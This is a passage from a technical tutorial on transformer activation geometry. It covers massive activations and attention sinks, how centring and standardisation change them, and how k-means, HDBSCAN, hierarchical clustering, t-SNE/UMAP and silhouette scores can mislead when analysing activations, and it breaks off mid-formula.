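In most large models, a few coordinates take extreme values at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named these values "massive activations". McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) report in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the 2024 definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so a fixed threshold misses it.

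The first token nearly always has massive activations, whichever word it is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. More than 98% of the entries developed massive activations there, and they rarely did so at later positions.

In Sun and colleagues' account, the first position can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular trigger direction. The feed-forward part of an early layer multiplies two projections of its input, so its output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. The residual stream carries this output through the middle layers, until one or a few late layers cancel it by adding values of opposite sign. Full stops and line breaks can go through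 the same process because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger down to one input coordinate. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. At the first token of one test sequence its value was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed random vectors into the responsible feed-forward part, swapping the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They found such a coordinate in all six models they examined. In their tests, a simplifying assumption that Sun and colleagues make about the feed-forward part held approximately in only one of the six.

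Once massive activations have formed, first tokens from different texts become nearly identical. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's activation hardly varied between inputs, or between layers after the one where the massive activation forms. Timkey and van Schijndel had seen the same similarity between inputs in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In layers 2 to 11, two first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens at other positions. Those lower averages are still well above zero, so the cone remains when first tokens are left out.

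Which tokens have massive activations depends on the model and on whether the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the first token and at the first delimiter, such as a full stop, while Llama-2-13B has them only at the first token. When the marker is added, Llama-2-7B's first word no longer has massive activations, but the full stop still does. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have them only when the marker is present. Finding these tokens by their activation norm is therefore safer than assuming their positions.

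The coordinates differ even between training runs of the same model. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. In the default run, the three coordinates with the largest values had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the top three were entirely different in each version. A list of outlier coordinates from one checkpoint therefore can't be reused for a model trained from another seed.

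### Massive activations and attention sinks

The tokens with massive activations are often also attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest why training makes the first token's activation so long. During training, error signals travel backwards through the attention weights, so a token that many later positions attend to receives signals from all of them. In the models they tested, the signal at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The normalisation step before attention divides the signal by a factor proportional to the activation's length, so a very long activation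 limits how much of the excess reaches the residual stream. When Chen and colleagues weakened these signals in another way, the massive activations shrank considerably, but the attention sinks remained.

Sun and colleagues reached the same separation by changing the architecture. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The standard design produced values of up to 3,818, and adding a normalisation at the end of each block reduced the maximum to 520. Their measure of the frequency of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. Training without weight decay, which normally pulls weights towards zero, raised the maximum to 12,275 but did not make sinks more common or improve prediction.

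Vemula argues that massive activations are harder to remove. He split the residual stream into a scratch stream and a protected stream used to compute the model's answer, and the protected stream still developed an outlier at the first token. But in the 290-million-parameter version, this outlier was only 7 times the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in the standard model. A known normalisation method reduced the standard model's figure to 6.8. The experiment shows that a small first-token outlier can reappear, but this is only weak evidence that large models need extreme ones.

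Some newer models may have no such outlier. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that a learned gate on the output of attention lowers the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and that Qwen3-Next uses this gate. Sun and colleagues found that such gates almost eliminate massive activations. The gpt-oss models use a different mechanism to let each attention head attend to nothing, yet they still develop massive activations at the first token, so the analyst has to check each model.

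### How one long activation dominates a layer

One very long vector among many short ones makes the whole set look nearly one-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this with a bound on the largest singular value. Stack the activations $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of one text as the rows of a matrix. The square of its largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most squared length that any single direction can account for:

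$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

The maximum is at least as large as the value for any direction one cares to try, so try the direction of the first token. Write $M$ for the squared length of the first token, $R$ for the summed squared lengths of all the others, and $\theta_i$ for the angle between token $i$ and the first. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

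where $\alpha$ is the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$, weighted by squared length. The total squared length is $M + R$, so one direction carries at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ of it.

If the first token in a 512-token text has length 60 and the others have length 1, then $M$ is 3,600, $R$ is 511, and one direction carries at least 3600/4111, or 88%, of the squared length. This holds even if the other tokens are all at right angles to the first. If each of them has a cosine of 0.5 with the first, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the bound rises to 91%.

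Centring does not remove the first token's dominance. If the 511 short activations are spread evenly around the origin, the mean vector has a length of only about 0.12, and after subtracting it the first token's direction still accounts for 88% of the variance. The first token barely affects the average cosine, because it is in only 0.4% of the pairs, so a cone has to come from the other tokens and their outlier coordinates.

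Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, including Pythia-410M, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. They tracked the length of the beginning-of-sequence token's activation vector, along with an entropy that is low when a few directions carry most of the squared length. The length rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and the entropy fell in the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound was almost equal to the measured values. Single-prompt tests on models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

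They also removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02 as it normally does, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks persisted after the same intervention, which is consistent with evidence that training can produce sinks without massive activations.

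Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a phase in which the model compresses information. The theorem alone does not support that interpretation, because the bound holds even if the activations of the other 511 tokens fill the space evenly. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show whether the other tokens' activations are compressed too.

### What a two-way clustering finds

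The same arithmetic affects k-means, a common method that divides points into $k$ groups to keep squared distances to the group centres small. Suppose the 511 short activations form two equal clusters that differ in meaning, with half of each activation's squared length due to its cluster centre. Dividing the text by meaning leaves a total squared distance of about 3,840, nearly all of it from the first token, while putting the first token in one group and everything else in the other leaves 511. With $k = 2$, k-means will therefore separate the first token and miss the division by meaning. If the first token is removed, dividing by meaning cuts the total from 511 to 256, so minimizing squared distance favours that division.

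In a sample from many texts, the first tokens form a tight group, separated from the rest by a wide gap. This is a real cluster, but it reflects position in the input, not language, since it would be the same if each text began with a different word. A small group with about as many members as there are texts is a sign of this kind of cluster. In an early example, *Cluster-Former* (2020) grouped activations inside a question-answering model and found that start markers tended to share one cluster.

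### Correcting the activations in order

The first correction is to remove the tokens with extremely long activations, usually the first token and sometimes delimiters. This doesn't change the cosines or distances between the remaining tokens, but it does change the mean and variances used in later corrections. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 3,000 at one token out of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 among the others. Including the extreme token raises the standard deviation to 95, so standardising would shrink the variation among the other tokens to about a hundredth of its proper size.

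Some models predict worse without their beginning-of-sequence marker. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found this for every Gemma model it tested. The analyst should therefore run the model with the marker and discard the marker's activation afterwards. Most full stops have ordinary activations and are part of the text, so the analyst should not discard all punctuation. Tuomi leaves out the first 16 positions as a precaution. This removes little of a long document but would delete most short sentences entirely.

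The next step, centring, removes the cone but leaves distances unchanged, so it has no effect on k-means. It also leaves the variance of each coordinate unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates still determined which pairs of activations looked similar after centring.

The mean also has to come from the same kind of text as the activations it is subtracted from. In Phi-2, Tuomi found a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 between mean vectors from two sets of prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 between prose and computer code, so subtracting a prose mean from code activations would leave part of the shift in place. The model's predictions depend on the mean direction. Removing each activation's component along it at layer 6 changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 1.43, compared with 0.02 for an equally large change in a random direction.

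Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has the same influence on distances. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, then compared the cosine between each pair's averaged vectors with the pair's rating. Standardising improved the match in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. Removing the mean and the seven main directions of variation also generally improved it, but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. These results favour standardising for comparing averaged word vectors, but it may not reveal better clusters among single occurrences.

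Standardising can even erase clusters. Take the artificial cloud with two centres at ±1 and noise of length 1, and suppose that one coordinate separates the centres while the other 767 hold only noise. The noise coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so standardising enlarges them almost 28 times and leaves the useful coordinate as it was. Distances within clusters grow from 1.41 to 39.17 and distances between clusters from 2.45 to 39.22, so the gap is now much smaller than the random variation between pairs, which is about 1. The clusters are still there in one coordinate, but no method based on distances will find them. If the difference between the centres were spread evenly over all the coordinates, standardising would enlarge everything equally and leave the clusters as distinct as before.

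Dropping the outlier coordinates avoids enlarging noise and leaves the remaining coordinates on their original scale, but it loses whatever the dropped coordinates encode. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined, these coordinates' values often fell into two groups, one of which came from full stops or from tokens in the first position. Dropping such a coordinate may therefore remove a real cluster of full stops, which is a problem when studying punctuation but useful when studying topics.

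Each correction can both reveal and remove structure, so the analyst should report the average cosine, the share of the top coordinate, IsoScore, and the clusters before and after every step. It also helps to state how many tokens were set aside and which ones. If a cluster disappears when one coordinate is dropped, listing the tokens with the highest and lowest values in that coordinate will usually show what the cluster was. A cluster that appears only after standardising depends on coordinates that vary little in the original activations, and the analyst should check that it reappears in a fresh sample of text.

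## Dividing activations into clusters

Cai and colleagues asked why models such as BERT work so well if almost all of a model's vectors point in nearly the same direction. They argue that the vectors form isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved sheets inside the larger space, and that isotropy exists within these structures.

This finding contradicts one interpretation of the cone, that the activations are a single mass of nearly interchangeable vectors. It is consistent with the high cosine similarities, because the same activations can form both a cone and clusters.

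The puzzle also has a simpler answer. In its last step, a model scores each vocabulary entry by taking the dot product of the entry's vector with the activation. A vector that all activations share adds the same amount to a given entry's score in every context. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, it therefore doesn't change how that score differs between contexts, however long the shared vector is.

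### Centring each cluster separately

Many random pairs combine activations from different clusters, and their cosines mostly reflect where the clusters lie. To study the structure within clusters, an analyst divides the activations into groups, subtracts each group's mean from its activations, and averages the cosines within each group.

Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, applied this calculation to transformers that forecast numerical series such as exchange rates. The variance in these models was spread extremely unevenly across directions. In Chronos-Bolt, which has 512 dimensions, a single direction held at least 80% of the variance in every layer. Plotted along the three main directions, the activations of all five models formed clusters that were separate or overlapped slightly. Shelim and colleagues divided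 the activations with k-means, centred each cluster, and took an average cosine near 0 as evidence of strong isotropy.

Centring produces such a value almost by itself, however. Call the centred activations of one group $y_1, \dots, y_n$. They add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i y_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|y_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} y_i \cdot y_j$$

The average dot product between different activations is therefore slightly negative, equal to minus the mean squared length divided by $n - 1$. If all the activations in a group of 1,000 have the same length, their average cosine is −0.001, whether they fill a ball or lie along a line.

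When a group of activations has a mean of 0, the average cosine between them can be well above 0 only if the group is lopsided. Suppose nine activations in ten lie at −1 on a line and the tenth lies at +9. Their mean is 0, but most pairs point the same way, so the average cosine is about 0.64.

Lopsided groups may explain some of what Shelim and colleagues found when they trained a small transformer on artificial series. The average cosine after centring was 0.0000023 on a linear series and 0.12 on white noise, and the forecasting error was far higher on the noise. They conclude that isotropy is associated with good forecasting. But no model can predict white noise, so the comparison does not show that the geometry caused the error.

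A low average cosine within groups is therefore weak evidence for isotropy. It is no evidence for clusters, because dividing any cloud of points in any way would give about the same value.

### Why two studies disagree about GPT-2

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, used the same procedure with a different measure and reached a different result for GPT-2. They took sentences from the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning, divided the vectors with k-means and centred each group. They then calculated the partition score, the measure that Machina and Mercer applied to stored vectors. For a direction $u$ of length 1 and vectors $w_i$, it uses the sum

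$$F(u) = \sum_i e^{u \cdot w_i}$$

The score is the smallest value of $F$ over the principal directions of the data, divided by the largest. It is 1 if $F$ is the same in all of these directions.

| Groups centred separately | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No centring | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.125 | 0.453 |
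| 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

Rajaee and Pilehvar call BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic after this treatment, though 0.26 is a low score for that description. GPT-2 remains far from isotropic, which conflicts with Cai and colleagues' result. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the conflict comes from using different measures, since Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity. In a plot of GPT-2's vectors after each group was centred, the points lay around a horizontal line. Points spread along a line in both directions from the origin have an average cosine near 0 even though nearly all their variance is in one direction. The algebra above supports this explanation, and both results for GPT-2 can be correct.

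The partition score rises with the number of groups even if there are no clusters. With as many groups as activations, every centred vector is zero, all the sums are equal and the score is exactly 1. Some of the rise for BERT and RoBERTa must come from this effect, but the study does not compare the models' activations with a cloud that lacks clusters.

The score also depends on the length of the vectors. Two points at ±1 on one axis and two at ±2 on another score 0.53. Multiplying all their coordinates by 10 leaves the shape unchanged but lowers the score to 0.00005. GPT-2's vectors are much further apart than those of the other models. In a separate test by Rajaee and Pilehvar, two occurrences of the same verb with the same tense and meaning were 48.8 apart on average in GPT-2, 13.4 in BERT and 5.9 in RoBERTa. After clustering, isotropy is lowest in GPT-2, higher in BERT and highest in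 RoBERTa, the reverse of their order by distance. Dividing each model's vectors by their typical length before scoring would show how much of GPT-2's low score comes from the shape of its activations.

Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed the main directions of variation from each group and measured how well the cosines between sentences matched people's ratings. On the STS Benchmark, GPT-2's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.62, compared with 0.56 when they removed directions from the whole set. BERT's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 with the groups treated separately and to 0.655 with the whole set, so the grouping added almost nothing.

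A 2022 reproduction, *[Re] A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, confirmed that the cluster-based method raises isotropy more than the global one. But it wasn't reliably useful on the language tasks, where it was sometimes better and sometimes worse, and some differences were within the margin of error. A side experiment on sentence structure also gave a different result for GPT-2. Some discrepancies remained after long correspondence with Rajaee and Pilehvar, even with the same data and preparation.

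The original study also claims that verbs occupy distinct regions according to tense. In BERT, occurrences of a verb with the same tense and meaning were 13.4 apart on average. The average was 14.2 when the meaning differed and 14.9 when the tense differed. Tense affected distance more than meaning did, but a difference of about 10% in average distance is far from enough to show separate regions with a gap between them.

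### K-means

Rajaee and Pilehvar divided their vectors with k-means, as did Shelim and colleagues. The method chooses $k$ centres $c_j$ to keep the following total of squared distances small:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i \min_{j \le k} \|x_i - c_j\|^2$$

It works in four steps:

1. Choose $k$ starting centres.
2. Assign each activation to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it.
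4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

No step can raise the total, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Analysts therefore run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. K-means++, a common way to choose starting centres, picks them one at a time and favours points far from those already chosen. An extremely long first-token activation is almost certain to become a starting centre, which is another reason to remove it beforehand.

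K-means returns $k$ groups whatever the data look like, so the analyst has to check how much the division lowers the total squared distance from points to their cluster centers. For a large sample from one round, bell-shaped cloud in 768 dimensions, cutting the cloud in half lowers this total by only about 0.08%. In the artificial cloud with two real clusters, the correct division lowers it by 50%.

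Because it minimises squared distance, k-means works best when the clusters are round and of similar size. Separating two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ activations whose means are a distance $D$ apart lowers the total by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} D^2$$

In a set of 1,000 activations, 990 might form a bell-shaped cloud and the other 10 a tight group at distance $D$ from its center. Separating the small group lowers the total squared distance to cluster centers by $9.9 D^2$. Cutting the large cloud across its longest direction, with standard deviation $s$, lowers it by about $630 s^2$. With $k = 2$, k-means therefore favors cutting the large cloud unless the small group is about eight standard deviations away. A group seven standard deviations away would be obvious in a plot, but k-means would not separate it.

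Curved sheets like those Cai and colleagues describe cause a related problem. K-means draws flat boundaries halfway between centres, so it divides a sheet into patches and may put two layers of a rolled-up sheet in the same group.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN searches for dense regions separated by sparser ones, which is closer to the definition of a cluster than the k-means objective is. It doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

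1. For each activation, find the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. This core distance is small in dense regions.
2. Define a new distance between two activations as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points further away from everything else.
3. Connect all the activations into a tree with the smallest possible total of these new distances.
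4. Remove the links from longest to shortest. The tree falls apart into smaller and smaller pieces.
5. Whenever a piece splits, count the parts. If both have at least the minimum cluster size, treat them as two new clusters. If one is smaller, treat it as stray points that have left the cluster.
6. Keep the clusters that last over the widest range of distances, and leave all other activations unassigned.

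The method can follow curved shapes because it groups points linked by a chain of close neighbours, even if the ends of the chain are far apart. For example, it can keep GPT-2's helix of positions in a single cluster.

The minimum cluster size strongly affects the outcome. If a topic contributes 40 activations and the minimum is 50, that topic can't form a cluster, however tight it is. If the minimum is 5, HDBSCAN may label chance irregularities in a smooth cloud as clusters. In high dimensions, most distances between points are similar, so differences in density are hard to detect. HDBSCAN may leave a large part of the sample unassigned, and a study should report how much.

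A less visible setting matters even more for deciding between one cone and several clusters. By default, the standard Python implementation does not allow the whole data set to count as a single cluster, so it returns either no clusters or at least two.

Allowing a single cluster can cause the opposite error. The program measures how long a cluster lasts in inverse distance, and it counts the whole data set as starting at infinite distance, where the inverse is zero. In the artificial cloud with two clusters, the whole set lasts until the link of length 2.45 breaks, which gives each point a score of 1/2.45, or 0.41. Each of the two clusters then lasts until its links of length 1.41 break, which gives each point a score of 1/1.41 − 1/2.45, or 0.30. Because the whole set scores higher, the program returns one cluster instead of two. An analyst should run both settings and look at the tree when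 they disagree.

### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical methods produce a tree of nested groups. They suit activations if small groups lie inside wider areas, as the emotion regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted seem to.

One way to build the tree is to start with each activation as its own group and repeatedly join the two closest groups. The result depends on how the distance between groups is defined. Single linkage uses the distance between their two nearest members, so it can find curved clusters, but a few stray points between two clusters are enough to join them. Ward's method joins the pair that least increases the total squared distance between activations and their group means, so like k-means, it tends to produce round groups of similar size. Merging usually requires the distances between all pairs of activations, which is impractical for a million activations.

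Splitting from the top takes less computation. The analyst applies k-means with $k = 2$ to the whole set, then repeatedly splits one of the resulting groups, usually the one with the largest total squared distance from its mean. But if an early split runs through the middle of a cluster, later splits can't reunite it, and the tree will show two similar branches far apart.

Repeated splitting turns even one round cloud into a complete tree with as many levels as the analyst allows, so a tree by itself is not evidence of a hierarchy. Each split needs its own test, such as whether it lowers the total by more than the same split does in an artificial cloud with equal variances and no gap.

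### Distance, sampling and the number of groups

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity determines whether activation length can separate clusters. For vectors of length 1, the two are equivalent:

$$\|x - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x, y)$$

Scaling every activation to length 1 and then running ordinary k-means is close to clustering by cosine. The two differ slightly because the mean of several unit vectors has length less than 1, and is shorter the more spread out the group is. Spherical k-means removes this difference by scaling the centres back to length 1.

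The order of centring and scaling matters. Scaling first preserves directions from the origin, which suits questions about the cone. Centring first makes directions relative to the mean, and scaling then enlarges activations close to the mean, whose directions may be mostly noise.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) shows that clusters can appear within a narrow range of directions. It applied spherical k-means to 3,072-dimensional embeddings of text from systems of several language models, with 300 embeddings per model family. The embeddings represent whole stretches of text, not single tokens. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between cluster centres was only 0.16, so their average cosine was about 0.84. A study that reported only the cosines would have found a cone.

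The clusters depend on the sample as much as on the distance measure. In ordinary text, a few token types supply a large share of all occurrences. Separating a large group usually reduces the k-means error more than separating a small one, so most of the centres end up among common types. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most of their clusters contained punctuation such as full stops and commas. Limiting each type to, say, 50 occurrences gives rarer words more influence, but the resulting clusters no longer describe the model's activations on ordinary text. Clustering both the full and limited samples shows which groups depend on frequency.

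Clustering occurrences still has an advantage over clustering one averaged vector per type, because occurrences of an ambiguous word can go to different groups. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, found that such groups resemble the output of topic models, statistical methods that sort the words in a collection of documents by subject. BERT and GPT-2 produced high-quality groups, but RoBERTa did not. The partition scores gave nearly the reverse ranking, with RoBERTa best and GPT-2 worst, so an even spread inside the groups evidently does not make them meaningful.

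A large $k$ can also be useful even when the data does not contain that many real clusters. *Capturing Evolution in Word Usage* (2020) grouped BERT's vectors for each word's occurrences to detect changes in meaning over time. It compared k-means, which did best with five clusters, with affinity propagation, which picks representative points and does not need $k$ in advance. Affinity propagation detected changes better, although k-means gave a smaller and more intuitive number of clusters. The paper attributes part of the difference to the number of clusters, and notes that detecting a shift in meaning is a different task from listing a word's senses.

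The silhouette scores in that study were close to zero. The study suggests that the clusters were probably not convex, but bent or hollow. There may instead have been no gaps between them. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) is more cautious about similar scores. It divided a language model's stored input vectors into 8 to 256 groups, using k-means++ with ten restarts, and obtained silhouette scores of 0.003 to 0.075. It uses these only to compare one set of vectors with another, not as evidence of well-separated clusters. In one of its divisions, the largest cluster consisted of reserved vocabulary entries that never occur in text, so a sample of activations from real text would not contain this cluster.

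### Reducing the dimensions first

Analysts often reduce activations to their first few principal components before clustering, which speeds up the calculation and can make clusters much clearer. In a large sample from the artificial cloud with two centres, keeping only three components shortens the distance between clusters from 2.45 to about 2.0 but shrinks the typical distance within a cluster from 1.41 to less than 0.1. The distance within a cluster shrinks so much because most of the noise is in the other 765 dimensions.

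The reduction helps here because the clusters differ in the direction with the most variance. In many language models, the directions with the most variance are outlier coordinates. If the groups of interest differ in a direction of modest variance, keeping only the first three components may discard the difference entirely. Three components held 83% of the variance in layer 2 of Moirai, one of the forecasting models that Shelim and colleagues studied, but the remaining 17% could still contain clusters. It is safer to repeat the clustering with, for example, 10, 50 and 200 components, and with all of them.

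Projecting points onto principal components can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so groups that are far apart in a principal-component plot are at least that far apart in the full space. The islands that Shelim and colleagues saw are therefore separated by real gaps in their samples. The absence of gaps in a plot does not rule out distinct groups, because they may be separated in a direction that the plot leaves out.

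### Why t-SNE and UMAP pictures do not prove clusters

Plots made with t-SNE or UMAP lack this property. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours. It sets the scale separately for each point so that points in dense and sparse regions have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a page to match these probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes unlinked points apart.

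Both methods therefore preserve which points are near each other at the expense of larger distances. Their adjustment for density makes tight and loose groups look similar in size, and empty space between two groups in the plot need not reflect a gap in the data. With a small neighbourhood setting, even points drawn at random from a single round cloud can form clumps, and a continuous strip can break into pieces that look like separate clusters.

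The personal blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* compares t-SNE and UMAP on the same vectors, BERT's stored embeddings. The overall layouts were quite different. Many of the same groups and curved strips appeared in both, but t-SNE placed the various kinds of number tokens closer together than UMAP did. Whether an analyst counted number words and digits as one large group or several would depend on which method they used. For this reason, the post hesitates to put much weight on the distances.

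Two-dimensional pictures of activations can suggest candidate clusters. The analyst can check a candidate in the original space by comparing the distances between its points with the distances to the nearest points outside it. The analyst can also make the same picture from data without clusters, for instance by shuffling each coordinate separately across the activations. If the shuffled data produce similar groups, the groups come from the method. Running k-means or HDBSCAN on the two-dimensional picture skips these checks and carries the picture's distortions over into the clusters.

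### Checking that the groups are stable

A real cluster should reappear when the analyst changes something that ought not to matter. To compare two divisions of the same activations, look at every pair and ask whether both divisions treat it alike, either by keeping the two activations together or by separating them. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs placed together in both divisions and corrects for the number expected by chance:

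$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. It does not depend on how the groups are numbered. It is a stricter measure than the percentage of activations that stay in the same group. If 100 activations form two groups of 50, and a second run moves five members of each group to the other, 90% of the activations stay in the same group, but the index is 0.64.

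The easiest check is to change the random seed, which changes the starting centres. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* included this check in its rule for choosing $k$. It listed the values of $k$ whose average silhouette score was within 0.005 of the best, discarded divisions with very small clusters, measured stability across starting points with the adjusted Rand index, and chose the smallest acceptable $k$. This rule avoids giving much weight to tiny differences in score. In a study of token activations, though, discarding divisions with very small clusters could discard a real group, such as first tokens.

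Agreement between seeds shows only that the program finds the same solution for one sample. In a harder test, the analyst fits the centres on two separate sets of texts, assigns activations from a third set to the nearest centre under each solution, and compares the two assignments. The sets should not share documents, because otherwise a cluster that reflects one document's subject could look general.

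Changing $k$ tests whether the groups depend on the number of clusters chosen. If there are five real clusters, moving from $k = 5$ to $k = 6$ should split one group and leave the other four nearly intact. If most of the boundaries move, the groups at $k = 5$ were probably arbitrary. The same comparison works for HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size and for the number of principal components.

Stability can rule out some false clusters but not all of them. K-means can cut one round cloud equally well in any direction, so new samples give unrelated divisions and an index near 0. If the cloud is elongated but has no gap, k-means cuts it across its longest direction in the same place every time, and the index is close to 1 for every seed and sample. A few outlier coordinates are enough to make a cloud of activations this elongated, so a stable two-way division still needs a plot of the activations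 along the line between the two centres, to check whether there are fewer of them in the middle.

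## Scoring clusters with silhouettes

A stable division may still have no gap between its groups. Most studies measure the separation with the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987) introduced in *Silhouettes*.

### The definition and its two uses

For an activation $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its group. Then take its average distance to the members of each other group, and let $b_i$ be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette is

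$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

An activation's silhouette score is close to 1 if the activation is much nearer on average to its own group than to any other, 0 if it is equally near to its own group and the nearest other group, and negative if another group is nearer. Rousseeuw sets the score to 0 for an activation that is alone in its group. The score for a whole division into groups is the average over all activations.

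In the artificial cloud with two clusters, every point has $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = \sqrt{6}$, so the score is $1 - \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.42. The shared mean does not affect distances, so the score is the same whether or not the cloud also forms a cone.

One use of silhouettes is to choose the number of groups. Analysts run a clustering program with several values of $k$ and keep the division with the highest average silhouette. The average falls if $k$ is too low, because merging clusters makes $a$ large, or too high, because splitting a cluster makes $b$ small. In the artificial cloud, moving from $k = 2$ to $k = 3$ splits one cluster, whose members then score about 0, and the average drops from 0.42 to 0.21. Rousseeuw's example used students' ratings of how much twelve countries differed. Two groups scored 0.28 and three scored 0.33, the highest value for any $k$. *Hyperdimensional Probe*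 (2025) used the method to decide how many groups to form from the layers of six language models.

Silhouettes can also score groups known in advance, such as token types or languages. *LASA* (2026) calculates two silhouettes at each layer from the same vectors, one grouping them by language and the other by meaning. A score of 0.1 is stronger evidence of clustering here than it is for k-means, because k-means fits its groups to the distances, while the languages were defined independently of the activations.

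In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used known groups to test whether parts of a model had specialised. They trained a second network to send a language model up to 16 extra vectors, and grouped these vectors by their position in the message. The silhouette was −0.17 after training on general text and 0.45 after training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. But in the Countdown model, the main directions of variation at one position captured 94% of the variance at another, on average. The groups were in different places but varied in much the same directions, which the silhouette does not measure.

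*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* tracked the silhouettes of labelled groups while gradually adjusting sentence and word vectors to suit four classification tasks. As the silhouettes rose, isotropy as measured by IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. But the paper's claim that isotropy and clusters are incompatible is too strong. Tight clusters of equal size at +1 and −1 on each of 768 axes would have equal variance in every direction and a silhouette close to 1. Isotropy and clusters must conflict only if there are too few clusters to spread over all the dimensions.

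### Why well-separated clusters can score near zero

If the noise in the artificial cloud has length 3 instead of 1, the distances become $\sqrt{18}$ within clusters and $\sqrt{22}$ between them, and the silhouette falls to 0.10. The clusters still don't overlap, because noise of length 3 over 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.11 in any one direction. The centres are 2 apart, which is about 18 standard deviations along the line that joins them. By a common rule of thumb, however, any silhouette below 0.25 is a sign of no real structure.

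The general formula explains the discrepancy. Let $\sigma$ be the length of the noise and $\Delta$ the distance between the two centres. Two activations in the same cluster differ only in their noise vectors, which are nearly at right angles, so their squared distance is $2\sigma^2$. For activations in different clusters, the squared distance between the centres is added. Therefore

$$s = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2 + 2\sigma^2}}$$

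Noise in every direction adds to $\sigma$, but the clusters differ in only one direction. If the noise is equally strong in $d$ directions and the centres are $D$ standard deviations apart, the formula becomes

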